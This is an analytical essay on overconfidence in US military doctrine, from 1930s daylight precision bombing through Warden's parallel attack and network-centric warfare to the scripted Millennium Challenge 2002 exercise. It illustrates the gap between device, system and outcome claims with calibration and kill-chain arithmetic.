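# Technological overconfidence in military doctrine and what it tells us about AI capability claims

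## What precision-strike and information-dominance doctrines claimed

Precision strike is attack with guided weapons meant to hit a chosen target with few shots. Information dominance is the claim that one side can know so much more than the other that it controls the course of the fighting. Since the 1930s, armed forces, especially those of the United States, have built doctrines on these ideas and their forerunners, and have promised that wars would therefore be short and predictable, with few deaths. Many of the weapons worked, but the wars turned out as promised far less often. The same armed forces now expect great things of artificial intelligence (AI), so this record bears on how far to trust claims about what AI can do.

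### Doctrine, and what follows from it

Doctrine is an armed force's official account of how it should fight. The U.S. Army's *Doctrine Primer* (2019) defines it as the body of knowledge that the Secretary of the Army has approved and that soldiers learn and use in operations. Doctrine has authority, but unlike policy, it is not an order, and officers may depart from it when they judge that the situation requires it.

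Many other military decisions depend on doctrine. When the Army wants to solve a problem, it can change its doctrine, organisation, training, equipment, leadership, personnel or facilities. It usually starts with doctrine, which is the quickest to change and can guide changes to the rest. An air force that teaches its officers that bombers can fight their way to a factory by day and hit it will ask for money for bombers and bombsights, train bombardiers, and see little reason to pay for long-range escort fighters. If the teaching is wrong, the air force will by then have budgeted for and bought the wrong mix of aircraft.

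The Army separates doctrine from concepts, which are proposals for fighting differently about five to fifteen years in the future. It tests concepts and discards some of them. Most of the grand promises about precision and information began as concepts, speeches or theories, and became doctrine only when someone wrote them into a manual. The U.S. Air Force's *A Primer on Doctrine* warns doctrine writers to draw on lessons from operations, not on "promising technologies", budget battles or fashionable catchphrases.

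### Accuracy needs information

*Proliferation of Precision Strike* (Huiss 2012), a report for the US Congress, defines precision strike as striking an adversary with guided munitions, such as bombs, missiles and torpedoes that can correct their course after launch. Most unguided bombs miss, so an air force has to send many for some to hit, whereas it needs only one or two guided bombs to get through.

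A precision-guided bomb is only as good as the information used to choose its target. In *Six Decades of Guided Munitions and Battle Networks*, Watts (2007) set out to study munitions alone but found the category too narrow, because "precision munitions" without "precision information" are wasteful. He therefore also studied the networks of sensors and command posts that supply the targets. This links precision strike to information dominance, because a force that can destroy whatever it sees is limited mainly by its ability to find targets.

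The U.S. Army's *Operating Environment*, the first chapter of a 1996 field manual, defines information dominance as a degree of information superiority that gives its possessor an operational advantage in a conflict while denying the same to the adversary. The Army likened it to air superiority. Libicki (1997), in *Information Dominance*, written at the Pentagon's National Defense University, thought the comparison poor. One air force can keep another on the ground, but one side's good information rarely stops the other side from using its own. The two sides also do not need the same information. In Somalia, American troops could see objects from far away, while their opponents understood the politics better. Libicki nevertheless reported that it was widely accepted in the Pentagon that American forces would be decisive to the extent that they had information dominance.

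The term "information superiority" never had a settled meaning. In a 2013 doctrine note, the UK Ministry of Defence admitted that its people had no consensus on what information superiority fundamentally is, which makes it hard to judge whether a force had it.

### From the 1930s to military AI

In the 1930s the Army Air Corps, forerunner of the U.S. Air Force, argued for daylight precision bombing, in which aircraft would pick out and destroy the particular plants an enemy's war effort depended on. The Air Force now cites this as an example of doctrine based on theory alone, because the bombers at first lacked the precision and survivability the theory required. Guided weapons appeared in combat in 1943, and that September German aircraft sank the Italian battleship *Roma* with radio-guided glide bombs. There were few such weapons, and Watts finds that they had no major influence on the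 war.

The Vietnam War brought together the two things that later doctrines promised, precision strike and information dominance. According to Huiss, American aircraft dropped more than 28,000 laser-guided bombs in Southeast Asia between 1968 and 1973, mainly on bridges and transport bottlenecks. The armed forces also scattered sensors along supply routes and fed the signals to computers, a system known as the electronic battlefield. General Westmoreland, the Army's chief of staff and a former commander of American forces in Vietnam, predicted in a 1969 speech (*Gen. Westmoreland on the Army of the Future*) that enemy forces on the battlefield would be "located, tracked, and targeted almost instantaneously".

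During the 1970s and 1980s the United States combined guided weapons with stealth aircraft, wide-area sensors and computer networks, hoping to stop a larger Soviet army without nuclear weapons. This was the "second offset" (the first was the nuclear build-up of the 1950s). Soviet theorists called such combinations reconnaissance-strike complexes, and by the early 1980s had concluded that they would approach nuclear weapons in destructive power. According to the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments' *Precision Strike*, both Americans and Soviets began forecasting in these years that precision strike would change war as much as Blitzkrieg or carrier aviation had.

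In the Gulf War of 1991, an American-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait with a ground campaign of about 100 hours and very few casualties of its own. The victory popularised the thesis of a revolution in military affairs (RMA), which held that sensors, computers and guided weapons had changed warfare fundamentally. Andrew Marshall, who ran the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, had adapted the idea from Soviet writings. *The AI “Revolution in Military Affairs”* (Daniels, 2022) defines an RMA more generally as a new combination of operational innovation and organisational change, often driven by technology, that makes older ways of fighting obsolete. Marshall held that technology only makes such a revolution possible, and that new ways of operating bring it about. Daniels argues that Marshall saw one revolution in a long series, but that after 1991 some practitioners mistook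 sensors and guided weapons for *the* revolution and expected technology to remove much of the confusion of combat.

*Warfare in the Information Age*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that the forty-page glossary in the Air Force's basic doctrine of March 1992 did not list "information warfare". Yet by 1996 the Joint Chiefs of Staff had made information superiority the central idea of *Joint Vision 2010*, their picture of future war. Network-centric warfare, which took shape in the same years, holds that linking sensors, commanders and weapons in one network yields decisive speed and awareness. Koudelka's *Network-Enabled Precision Guided Munitions* describes a network "in which the whole is greater than the sum of its parts". Effects-based operations, which spread in the same period, is a style of planning that starts from the desired change in the enemy's behaviour and works back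 to the actions expected to cause it. The American command that had promoted it dropped it in 2008.

The Third Offset, which the Pentagon announced in 2014, added AI, autonomous weapons and closer collaboration between people and machines. Daniels judged in 2022 that AI was unlikely to reshape military affairs soon, partly because neither the United States nor China had reorganised its forces around it. Small drones have since transformed the front in Ukraine. *Colin Gray, the RMA, and the Rise of Drone Warfare* (Wirtz, 2025) treats them as the next phase of the same information revolution. AI-assisted targeting in the 2026 war on Iran is the latest step.

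### Three sizes of claim

People have made claims of very different sizes about all this, often in the same breath.

A *device claim* is a claim that a component works. A modest example is "This bomb will land within fifteen feet of the spot the laser marks." Watts reports that laser-guided bombs achieved an overall accuracy of about 10 to 15 feet from their first combat trials in 1968, and that nearly half hit.

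A *system claim* is that the whole organisation using the device, including its sensors, analysts, commanders and crews, works in combat against an enemy trying to stop it. "Our aircraft will find a tank column on the move and destroy it before it arrives" is a system claim. It held in 1991 on the road to Khafji, in Saudi Arabia, where a radar aircraft picked out Iraqi tank platoons and coalition forces destroyed them piecemeal. Libicki, who describes this episode, adds that the same approach achieves much less against pick-up trucks with machine guns on the back, because they look very like pick-up trucks carrying harmless machinery. So a system claim may hold against one kind of enemy but not another, even when the equipment is the same.

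An *outcome claim* is a claim that using the system wins the war. Dick Cheney, as Secretary of Defense, came close to making one in 1993 when he wrote that regional crises required people and a technological edge good enough "to win quickly and with minimum casualties". *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* quotes this line and contrasts it with the 2003 Iraq war, in which the guided weapons hit their targets and the networked force quickly beat Iraq's regular army. An insurgency followed, and the war's political aims, which bombing could not achieve, remained unmet. According to Wirtz, the strategist Colin Gray had warned in 1996 that precision strike might play only a subsidiary part in such deeply political conflicts.

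Military technologies have commonly worked as devices but failed to produce the promised outcomes, though there are exceptions. Some devices have failed too. The US Navy spent about $500 million over fifteen years on an electromagnetic rail gun and cancelled it in 2021, partly because the barrel wore out too fast. In the 1991 Gulf War, the technology did produce the promised outcome, but the aim was limited and the fighting took place in open desert. Sceptics have also been wrong. In 1977 government auditors criticised the plan for GPS, the satellite navigation system, because its users had not formally established a need for it. American forces now carry GPS on nearly everything that moves and worry about depending on it too much.

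"Abandoned" therefore describes a particular doctrine, such as effects-based operations, and not guided weapons. The Congressional Research Service (2025) reported in July 2025 that the Pentagon was asking Congress for money to buy more of these weapons. Doctrine can also lag behind effective weapons. Laser-guided bombs were highly effective in Southeast Asia in 1972, yet Watts finds that the Air Force did not fully embrace guided munitions until 1991, partly because its fighter pilots prized their own skill at dive-bombing.

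### Overconfidence as a number

To call a forecaster overconfident is to say more than that the forecast failed. Take a set of predictions, each with a stated probability. Overconfidence is the average stated probability minus the share of the predictions that came true:

overconfidence = average stated probability − share that came true

Suppose a planning staff makes ten predictions about a new weapon and gives each a 90 per cent chance. If nine come true, the gap between the staff's confidence and its success rate is zero, so it is well calibrated even though one prediction failed. If six come true, the gap is 90 − 60 = 30 percentage points. A negative gap means underconfidence. The measure works only if the staff words each prediction as the outcome it thinks more likely, because a 10 per cent chance that the weapon fails is the same judgement as a 90 per cent chance that it works.

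*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) applies this measure to 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners, who estimated the chances that statements about world affairs were true. Statements they gave a 90 per cent chance were true 57 per cent of the time, a gap of 33 points. All nineteen groups were overconfident. But these were quick survey answers, and officials take more trouble over real decisions. An earlier study of 1,514 forecasts that Canadian intelligence analysts made as part of their work found underconfidence. The survey is good evidence about the intuitions officers bring to a briefing on a new weapon, but weaker evidence about what a careful staff would conclude after months of work.

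Bad luck can look like overconfidence when there are only a few predictions. A general who gives himself a 70 per cent chance of winning a battle and loses may have judged the odds correctly, since he should expect to lose three such battles in ten. With more predictions, luck is easier to rule out. If the planning staff's ten predictions were independent and each had a 90 per cent chance of coming true, six or fewer would come true only about once in eighty tries. But predictions about one weapon in one war are seldom independent. A single hidden flaw or clever enemy can make them all fail, and then ten failures are not much better evidence of overconfidence than one.

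A more basic difficulty with the military record is that the people who made the promises rarely attached a number. In 1966 Stanley Resor, Secretary of the Army, spoke of "the high probability that the design objectives will be achieved" in Nike-X, a planned defence against ballistic missiles. The programme's descendant went into service at one site in 1975 and closed within months, because of its cost and doubts that it could stop a large attack. Without a stated probability, the gap between promise and performance can't be calculated, so for most doctrines it has to be argued for from repeated confident promises and their results.

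Strategic misrepresentation is knowingly optimistic forecasting to win approval or money. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* lists it, along with rivalry between the services, among the causes of inflated projections. A programme manager who privately gives a weapon a 40 per cent chance of success but tells Congress 90 is not overconfident. Yet if such weapons succeed four times in ten, the public record shows the same 50-point gap as if the manager had believed the forecast. It may be possible to tell misrepresentation from overconfidence using private papers, but not from the published forecast. Officers who believe that forecast and write a doctrine around it are overconfident, even though the manager was not.

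## How an accurate weapon became a promise of quick victory

Almost all the officers who built these doctrines reasoned from an accurate bomb to victory in several smaller steps. Most of these steps looked reasonable at the time, and some turned out to be true. The errors were usually in the later steps, about what would happen after the weapon hit its target, for which engineering could not supply evidence.

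### Stopping an economy from the air

The Air Corps Tactical School, which moved to Maxwell Field in Alabama in 1931, taught many of the officers who later planned and led the American bombing of Germany. Its instructors never set their theory down in a single document, but West (1999), in *Warden and the Air Corps Tactical School*, reconstructed it from their lectures and course texts. In outline it runs:

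1. Bombers will get through any defence.
2. In daylight, from high altitude, they can hit particular factories.
3. A modern economy is a web, so the loss of a few vital plants will disable the rest.
4. The resulting hardship will break civilians' will to go on.
5. The public will force its government to make peace.

The instructors had some evidence for the claim about vital plants, nearly all of it American. Major Donald Wilson, a former railway man, knew that losing a few links could disrupt a whole rail system. The school also learned that much of American aircraft production had been held up for lack of one specialised propeller spring, which a single firm made. From 1935 to 1940 instructors surveyed American industry for similar weak points, and assumed that any other great power's industry would resemble it. They knew less about morale. In a 1939 lecture Major Muir Fairchild pointed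 to the price rises, fuel shortages and labour unrest that the United States had suffered in the First World War. But those troubles had not driven the United States to make peace, so they were weak evidence that similar troubles would drive an enemy to do so.

The best-known part of the theory was the Norden bombsight, which corrected for wind and the aircraft's speed and used the autopilot to fly the bomber to the release point. After a successful test in 1935, the school believed it could at last hit pinpoint targets from high altitude. In 1940 Theodore Barth, the president of the Norden company, said a 15-foot square was not a very difficult target from 30,000 feet. *Daylight Precision Bombing* (Correll, 2008) compares this claim with the Air Corps' practice scores for the same year, when the average bombardier missed by 400 feet from an altitude of 15,000 feet.

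The planners expected less accuracy than the salesman claimed. AWPD-1, the air war plan that four former instructors wrote in August 1941, gave a heavy bomber at 20,000 feet a 1.2 per cent chance of hitting a 100-foot square. It therefore called for about 220 bombers to have a 90 per cent chance of destroying such a target. The arithmetic is sound if each bomber aims independently, since the chance that all 220 miss is then 0.988 to the power of 220, or about 7 per cent. Over Germany, however, formations came to drop their bombs when the lead bombardier did. His error could then send every bomb wide in the same direction, so adding bombers helped much less than the formula implied.

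Combat also made the errors larger. Cloud, smoke and anti-aircraft fire spoiled the aim, and enemy fighters forced the bombers into formations whose bombs fell in a wide pattern. According to *AWPD 42 Tab C*, a wartime planning paper, average errors in the early raids ranged from 390 to 2,890 feet, and the planners settled on 1,000 feet as a working figure, about one and a half times the error in target practice. Correll puts the 1943 average higher, at 1,200 feet. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey (1987), whose 1945 findings the Air University reprinted, concluded that about 20 per cent of the bombs aimed at precision targets fell within 1,000 feet of the aiming point, with a peak of 70 per cent in February 1945. Correll gives a higher overall figure of 31.8 per cent for the Eighth Air Force, the main American bomber force in Britain, presumably because the two counts cover different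 raids. Even bombs that fell within 1,000 feet often missed the target, because a circle of that radius covers some 72 acres and a 500-pound bomb was lethal to a distance of only 60 to 90 feet.

Yet inaccuracy is not the whole explanation, because some raids did hit their targets. Plants around Schweinfurt made about half of Germany's ball bearings, which were essential to its war industry. On 17 August 1943 American bombers damaged them so badly that output there in September was 35 per cent of its earlier level. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey nevertheless found no evidence that the attacks on ball bearings had any measurable effect on essential war production. Machine tools survived the destruction of the buildings around them. The Germans drew on large stocks, redesigned equipment to use other bearings and dispersed the industry. Target analysts came to call this sort of slack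 "cushion", a term that the CIA's *Beginnings of Air Targeting* describes as "unlovely but useful". The Tactical School had not allowed for such slack when it pictured the economy as a web.

The bombers did not reliably get through, either. The Americans lost 36 of 200 bombers in the August raid and 62 of 228 in a second raid on 14 October, when the bombers flew beyond the range of their escort fighters. American commanders then left Schweinfurt alone for four months. The Germans used that time to recover, so underestimating their defences made the mistake about the economy worse.

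Defenders of the theory can fairly point out that ball bearings received only about half of one per cent of the bombs dropped in the air war, and that attacks on oil worked better. By the spring of 1944 long-range escorts had worn down the German fighter force, and the bombers turned to the plants that made synthetic fuel. Monthly output fell from 316,000 tons to 17,000 by September. Early in 1945 the Germans massed 1,200 tanks on the Vistula, where they ran out of petrol and the Russians overran them. So vital plants did exist, but disabling them was slow. Leuna, the largest, took 22 attacks over a year because thousands of workers kept repairing it.

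The last two steps, from hardship to peace, held up worst. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey studied a cross-section of Germans and found that bombing lowered their morale. Most of all they wanted the war to end, and the investigators thought that a free vote would have ended it well before the surrender. But Germany was a police state, and people mostly went on working. Much of this evidence concerns British night raids on cities, which Germans feared far more than the American daylight raids, so it seems unlikely that bombing factories alone would have done better. However, the Allies never tested the school's theory in the way its instructors intended. They planned from the start to win by invading, and used the bombers partly to prepare for the invasion.

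### From a power station to a government's decision

Half a century later Colonel John Warden had the accurate weapons that the Tactical School had lacked. In August 1990 his planning staff at the Pentagon drew up an air plan against Iraq called Instant Thunder. He published the theory behind it in 1995 as "The Enemy as a System". Warden pictured a country as five rings, with leadership at the centre, then "organic essentials" such as electricity and oil, then infrastructure, then the population and, outermost, the armed forces. Earlier air forces had attacked a few targets at a time, which gave the enemy a chance to repair and adapt. Warden argued that an air force with stealth aircraft and guided bombs could strike many vital points at once. He called this parallel attack, and expected it to cause strategic paralysis, leaving the enemy's leaders without the physical means to resist.

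Warden summed up the reasoning in a formula:

physical × morale = outcome

Warden thought morale too hard to predict, so he proposed to drive the physical term of his formula so close to zero that even the best morale would not help. However, nobody had measured either term, and the formula expresses Warden's belief without adding any evidence for it. West shows that the resulting theory is close to the Tactical School's, except that the School's instructors expected the people to demand peace, while Warden expected the leaders to have no choice. Warden also wrote that precision weapons change war "from one of probability to one of certainty". That is nearly true of whether a guided bomb will hit a known point, but Warden made the claim about war itself.

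Lieutenant Colonel David Deptula, who had worked in Warden's group, became the principal planner of the air attacks in the 1991 Gulf War. His first attack plan had a column headed "effects", in which he wrote what each strike was supposed to achieve. Effects-based operations grew out of this practice, which is a sensible way to plan. If the aim is to silence a headquarters, one bomb that drives the staff out may do as well as eight that flatten the building, and the other seven can be used elsewhere. The Air & Space Forces Association's *The Assault on EBO* (2013), a defence of the doctrine from the airmen's side, reports that the Iraqis shut down some power plants to avoid attack, which achieved the effect without any bombs. It also reports that the coalition struck about 150 sets of targets on the first day, more than the Allies struck over central Europe in 1942 and 1943 together.

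Retired Marine general Paul Van Riper was the strongest opponent of effects-based operations, but even he agreed that Warden and Deptula were right to make planners think about systems instead of lists of targets. He objected most to a later version from U.S. Joint Forces Command, which developed concepts for all the services. The command had added computer models of the enemy and a checklist of dozens of steps. Deptula also disliked this version. When General James Mattis withdrew the doctrine in 2008, he objected that it assumed "a level of unachievable predictability".

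But Warden's own version already required a prediction of that kind, as the case for bombing the electricity supply shows. The argument is that bombs will stop the generators, the blackout will hamper the government and its forces, and the leaders will therefore give way. In Iraq, the first two steps happened. A passage from Richard Davis's history *Decisive Force*, which the Danish Peace Academy reproduces, describes how the air attacks cut off power to every major Iraqi city in little more than a week, disrupted the work of government and forced the air-defence system onto backup generators.

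*Strategic Attack of National Electrical Systems* (Griffith, 1994) examined the bombing of power systems in the Second World War, Korea, Vietnam and Iraq. Planners had justified these attacks as a way to lower civilian morale, put pressure on leaders, hamper the armed forces and slow war production. Griffith, an Air Force major, found that only the last reason was valid, and only in a long war against a country that made its own arms without outside help. Leaders who go to war are usually determined, and they and their armies prepare for power cuts. Civilians are less well protected, and the resulting deaths and disease may turn foreign opinion against the attacker.

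Griffith studied attacks on only one kind of target, and an advocate of parallel attack would object that the strategy depends on hitting many kinds at once. Griffith had considered this objection. In North Vietnam, where American aircraft also attacked other targets, he found no sign that the loss of power had weakened the air defences, strained fuel supplies or reduced imports. However, his sample of four wars was small, and much of the information on Iraq was secret when he wrote.

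The course of the Gulf War is harder for the advocates to explain. The Air & Space Forces Association says that by the first morning Saddam Hussein had lost the ability to mount a coherent military response. Yet Iraqi armour attacked towards Khafji about twelve days later, and Iraq gave up Kuwait only after 38 days of bombing and a ground offensive. The bombing contributed a great deal to that result, although government auditors later disputed some of the claims for particular weapons. But much of its effect came from wearing down the Iraqi army in the field, the outermost of Warden's rings. The war offers little support for the idea that a government will give in because it has lost its power grid and telephones.

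### Business as evidence

The founders of network-centric warfare drew much of their evidence from companies, whereas Warden had drawn his from wars. Munro reported in *Just-in-Time Warfare* (June 1997) that a senior Pentagon official wanted the armed forces to use information networks for supplies and services as Wal-Mart did for its shops. The following January, Vice Admiral Arthur Cebrowski and John Garstka gave the idea its best-known form in *Network Centric Warfare* (1998). They argued that computers, business and the economy had evolved together and that warfare was about to change too. They proposed three overlapping grids, one of sensors, one for command and one of weapons.

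*The Implementation of Network-Centric Warfare*, a later brochure from the Pentagon's Office of Force Transformation, which Cebrowski directed, argues that a good network makes a force dramatically more effective. In this argument, units on the network share more information, which gives them all the same, better picture of the battle (shared awareness). They can then coordinate without waiting for detailed orders (self-synchronisation), and commanders can decide faster. The brochure describes these tenets as "a working hypothesis". In the extreme case, called lock-out, a force acts so quickly that its opponent has no useful option left.

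The business cases were meant to make the later steps believable. Wells (2003), in *Managing the Double Edge Sword of Network-Centric Warfare*, traces self-synchronisation to Wal-Mart's tills. When a shop sold an item, the system ordered a replacement directly from the supplier, without going through a central purchasing department. The idea of lock-out came from the video market, where VHS had driven out the rival Beta format.

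Both comparisons leave out something essential to war. Wells, a Marine major, pointed out that Wal-Mart's system might not work so well if every shop moved ten kilometres each day, as military units do, with no logistics staff to redirect the lorries. Wal-Mart also has no enemy trying to stop its deliveries. VHS won because customers and video shops settled on one format, and a company whose format they reject has to leave the market. War has no customers to make that choice, and a loser who refuses to leave can carry on fighting by other means. The choice of examples is also a problem, because anyone who studies only firms that came to dominate their markets will find that many had excellent networks, but will not learn how many firms with excellent networks failed.

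Military doctrine also borrowed Metcalfe's law from business, the idea that a network's power grows with the square of the number of its members. This is because *n* members can form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 10 members have 45 possible links and 100 have 4,950. But the formula counts every possible link, and most of them would be useless to a tank crew under fire.

Alberts, Garstka and Stein developed the idea in their 1999 book *Network Centric Warfare*, and they were more careful than their reputation suggests. They said they were not experts, because nobody yet was, and called network-centric warfare "far more a state of mind than a concrete reality". They said that the armed forces should apply lessons from business only where these proved applicable, and admitted that nobody knew whether networks would make American forces more or less vulnerable. They also argued, sensibly, that units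 sharing an imperfect picture are better off than units each working in ignorance. Yet they still treated successful companies as a preview of a possible military future. They also cited the Norden bombsight as a military precedent, and credited it and the P-51 escort fighter together with making daylight bombing deadlier and safer. The wartime record supports their claim about the P-51 much better than their claim about the bombsight.

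The sharpest reply came from a Marine colonel, T. X. Hammes, whose *War Isn't A Rational Business* argued that a business model assumes rational decisions, while war is emotional and often irrational. No possible gain could have justified the European powers' fighting on after the stalemate of 1916, yet they fought for two more years. Hammes also asked how one could lock out a suicide bomber who is willing to die to kill a single person. He added to Metcalfe's law his own suspicion that a system's complexity grows with the cube of its size and that reliability falls as complexity rises, though he had no more proof of this than the enthusiasts had of their claims.

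Hammes's examples are more convincing than his slogan. In Mogadishu in 1993, Somali fighters mixed with the city's population, so American sensors could not pick them out, and 19 Americans died in a raid there, by his count. In early 1998, facing overwhelming American force in the Gulf, Saddam Hussein dispersed his troops, prepared to absorb an attack, and at the last moment agreed to weapons inspections, which moved the contest to the United Nations. His response looks shrewd, though Hammes presented it as "illogical". It exposes a weakness in lock-out, which assumes that the opponent will compete in the market where the Americans lead. Even a fully rational opponent has good reason to avoid that market.

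Hammes also listed what the United States did not know about Iraq after seven years of close attention, beginning with where Saddam kept his weapons of mass destruction. After the 2003 invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles. American intelligence had wrongly judged that the weapons existed, and Hammes, despite his scepticism, had also assumed they did. A network would have spread that mistake to every unit at once. Shared awareness helps a force only to the extent that the shared information is accurate, and better connections between units do not by themselves make it more accurate.

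### What a better weapon adds

Simple arithmetic nevertheless gives the advocates of networks a good argument. A kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to judging the result of the strike. The attacker has to find the target, fix its position, track it, select a weapon and get approval to use it (a step known as "target"), engage, and assess the damage. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the weapon is poor and the engage step succeeds 30 per cent of the time, while each of the other five succeeds 70 per cent of the time. If the steps are independent, the chance that all six succeed is:

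0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 ≈ 0.05, or 5 per cent

Now a much better weapon raises the engage step to 90 per cent:

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.9 ≈ 0.15, or 15 per cent

The manufacturer can truthfully say that overall success has tripled. But the force still fails about 85 times in 100, and even a weapon that never missed would raise success only to 17 per cent. If the weapon stayed at 90 per cent and a network raised the other five steps to the same level, success would reach 53 per cent. Once the weapon is accurate, most of the remaining gain would come from improving the rest of the chain, as Cebrowski and Garstka wanted to do.

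The result also depends on the target. A bridge stays in a known place, so finding, fixing and tracking it are nearly certain to succeed. If those three steps succeed 100 per cent of the time and the other two still succeed 70 per cent of the time, the same new weapon raises overall success from 15 to 44 per cent. A planner who has seen what guided bombs do to bridges may therefore expect far too much of them against missile launchers that move every few hours.

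Multiplying the figures is correct, even for steps that influence one another, if each percentage is the success rate on missions where all the earlier steps have succeeded. The result can be badly wrong if each percentage is an average over all missions. Suppose that the five supporting steps all work in clear weather, which occurs on 70 per cent of days, and all fail on other days. Each step averages 70 per cent, and all five succeed together 70 per cent of the time, but multiplying gives 17 per cent. If the weapon itself works equally well in any weather, the improvement raises the whole chain's success rate from 21 to 63 per cent. If the steps instead tend to fail on different days, at least one may fail on every mission, and overall success can be zero. A staff that has tested each component only separately can't tell which case applies until it tests the whole chain.

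An opponent can also make the steps depend on one another, because accurate weapons give him a reason to hide. Suppose he responds with camouflage and dispersal, which cut the chance of finding a target from 70 to 30 per cent. Overall success is then about 6.5 per cent, hardly more than the 5 per cent the force had with the old weapon, even though the new one works as its maker promised.

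## Why exercises and peacetime tests confirmed the doctrine

Armed forces try to test the whole chain before a war by setting staffs, ships and aircraft against a mock enemy. These exercises combine real troops with computer simulation, and controllers decide who has hit what. In the best-documented trial of the information-age doctrines, the mock enemy won within minutes. The controllers then restarted the exercise and arranged for the other side to win.

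### When a test becomes a demonstration

An exercise rehearses known procedures with real forces, whereas an experiment tests a hypothesis. War on the Rocks' *Six Rules for Wargaming* takes these definitions from the US Naval War College and adds the war game, in which opposing players' decisions shape events and no real forces move. An exercise has to run to the end for the troops to get their training, but an experiment has to be able to fail.

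Even a well-run military experiment proves less than a laboratory one. The Defense Science Board (2003), a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, pointed out that military operations are too complex, and depend too much on human behaviour, for anyone to control the variables as a physicist would. Each trial is a single battle against one opponent, so it can expose an unsuspected weakness but can't rule out others.

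How much a win counts for depends on how often a bad concept would also have won. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a sound concept wins 80 per cent of free contests and an unsound one wins 30 per cent, and that an observer starts out thinking the two equally likely. After a win, the chance that the concept is sound is:

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.3) ≈ 0.73, or 73 per cent

After a loss, the observer's probability that the concept is sound is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.7), or about 22 per cent. But if the controllers guarantee the win, sound and unsound concepts both succeed every time, so the observer's probability stays at 50 per cent. The staff may still learn a good deal from what is now a demonstration rather than a test, but the win is no evidence for the concept.

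This can happen without any intent to cheat, because controllers may write the claim under test into the scoring rules. *Millennium Challenge* (Zenko, 2015) describes a 2001 exercise called Unified Vision, in which Van Riper, the critic of effects-based operations, played the enemy. The controllers told him that the American side had destroyed all 21 of his deeply buried missiles. The American commander had never known where the missiles were, but the controllers assumed that future sensors would find them. U.S. Joint Forces Command, which ran the exercise, then reported to Congress that the exercise had corroborated effects-based operations. Van Riper complained, and the command promised him that the next year's exercise would be honest and free.

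### Millennium Challenge 2002

That exercise, Millennium Challenge, ran from 24 July to 15 August 2002. It cost about $250 million and involved 13,500 service members, with live forces at nine sites and simulations at seventeen. It was set in 2007, and its main subject was "rapid decisive operations", the idea that American forces could end a war in weeks instead of months. In *Millennium Challenge 2002*, Myers (2002), an analyst at the command, gives the hypothesis that a strengthened joint headquarters using effects-based operations could win rapidly and decisively against a determined enemy. An "operational net assessment", a shared analysis of the enemy as a set of connected systems, would guide these operations.

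Many other people were using the same event for their own trials, which needed the simulated war to continue. *Fleet Battle Experiment Juliet* (Gallup, Schacher and Jensen, 2003) lists twelve Navy initiatives, from mine warfare to missile defence, and a study of how sailors slept aboard a new high-speed vessel.

General Buck Kernan, who headed Joint Forces Command, chose Van Riper to lead the enemy side, Red, and said beforehand that Red could win. The American side, Blue, opened with an ultimatum that ended in a demand for surrender. Van Riper expected an attack and decided to strike first. He sent his most sensitive orders by courier, and his airfields signalled to aircraft with lights so that Blue would hear no radio traffic. As the fleet came within range in the Gulf, his forces fired missiles from land, commercial ships and low-flying aircraft, while speedboats full of explosives rammed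 Blue's ships. The salvo overwhelmed the fleet's defences. By Zenko's account it sank 19 ships, including the aircraft carrier, and Van Riper recalled that it was over in five or ten minutes.

Kernan had the ships refloated. The clearest account of what followed is Van Riper's *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), a secret report he wrote while the exercise was still running. The Pentagon declassified part of it in 2024, eleven years after a request and following a review by five agencies, according to the National Security Archive (2024), a non-profit that pursues the release of government records. According to the report, the controllers worked backwards from the smallest fleet Blue needed to carry on, and ruled that Red had destroyed only four ships, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship.

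From 29 July the exercise director gave orders directly to Van Riper's chief of staff, and Van Riper soon stepped down as commander. The controllers had Red switch on air-defence radars so that Blue could find and destroy them. They forbade Red to fire on Blue's troop transports, and under new night-time rules only Blue could start a fight on land. They also refused to let Red use its chemical weapons, and later let Blue's senior adviser decide where Red kept them. When Blue could not muster enough force to take four islands, the controllers scripted a surrender on two of them.

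Some of the scripting supplied the information that Blue's new methods were supposed to produce. Blue's commander praised one planned raid as a success for the operational net assessment. Van Riper reports that the intelligence for the raid had come from the controllers, who afterwards "reverse-engineered" the raid to fit the assessment's database. Blue began hunting for Red's commander on 1 August but could not find him with its simulated sensors. From 5 August the controllers scripted his location each day, until a Blue raid killed him, as planned, on 9 August.

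Van Riper was not neutral, and Zenko says he set out to expose the concepts' shortcomings. But his opponents came to agree with him that the exercise was scripted. Zenko quotes a passage from the *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* in which U.S. Joint Forces Command concedes that the controllers constrained Red until "the end state was scripted", and that this ensured a Blue victory. The report's opening summary nonetheless calls the event the most extensive and realistic assessment of the concepts to date.

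### The restart and the verdict

The organisers had good reasons for refloating the fleet. At a press conference that September, Kernan explained that real paratroopers and marines were waiting to land and that he had their transport aircraft for only 36 hours (Department of Defense, *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned*, 2002). The landing could not go ahead without a fleet. General Peter Pace, vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, made the same case in a remark quoted in the blog post *How MC 02 played out from USJFCOM's perspective*. He said a player killed on the first day could sit idle or come back to life and provide "13 more days' worth of experiment".

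Kernan also had a fair complaint about the defeat itself. The live ships had to keep to peacetime training lanes close to the coast, and the computers moved the simulated fleet there too, although the Navy would normally have stayed over the horizon. The simulated ships' self-defence systems began shooting at civilian traffic, so the controllers switched them off. The software had also left Blue's missiles unable to shoot down missiles fired from aircraft, but according to Van Riper's report, a retired naval officer recalculated the losses without any hits from those missiles and found that Blue would have lost just one ship fewer. His correction did not account for the ships' position or the disabled self-defence systems, so nobody knows how many ships a real fleet would have lost.

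The surprise is harder to explain away. Major General Dean Cash, who directed the experiment, could see both sides' plans and watched Blue's staff miss the coming attack, though he thought Blue's commander had sensed it. He told reporters that the operational net assessment was supposed to let them "see all, know all", and that "obviously, it failed". This was probably the most useful finding of the exercise, and it came from the few days when Red was free.

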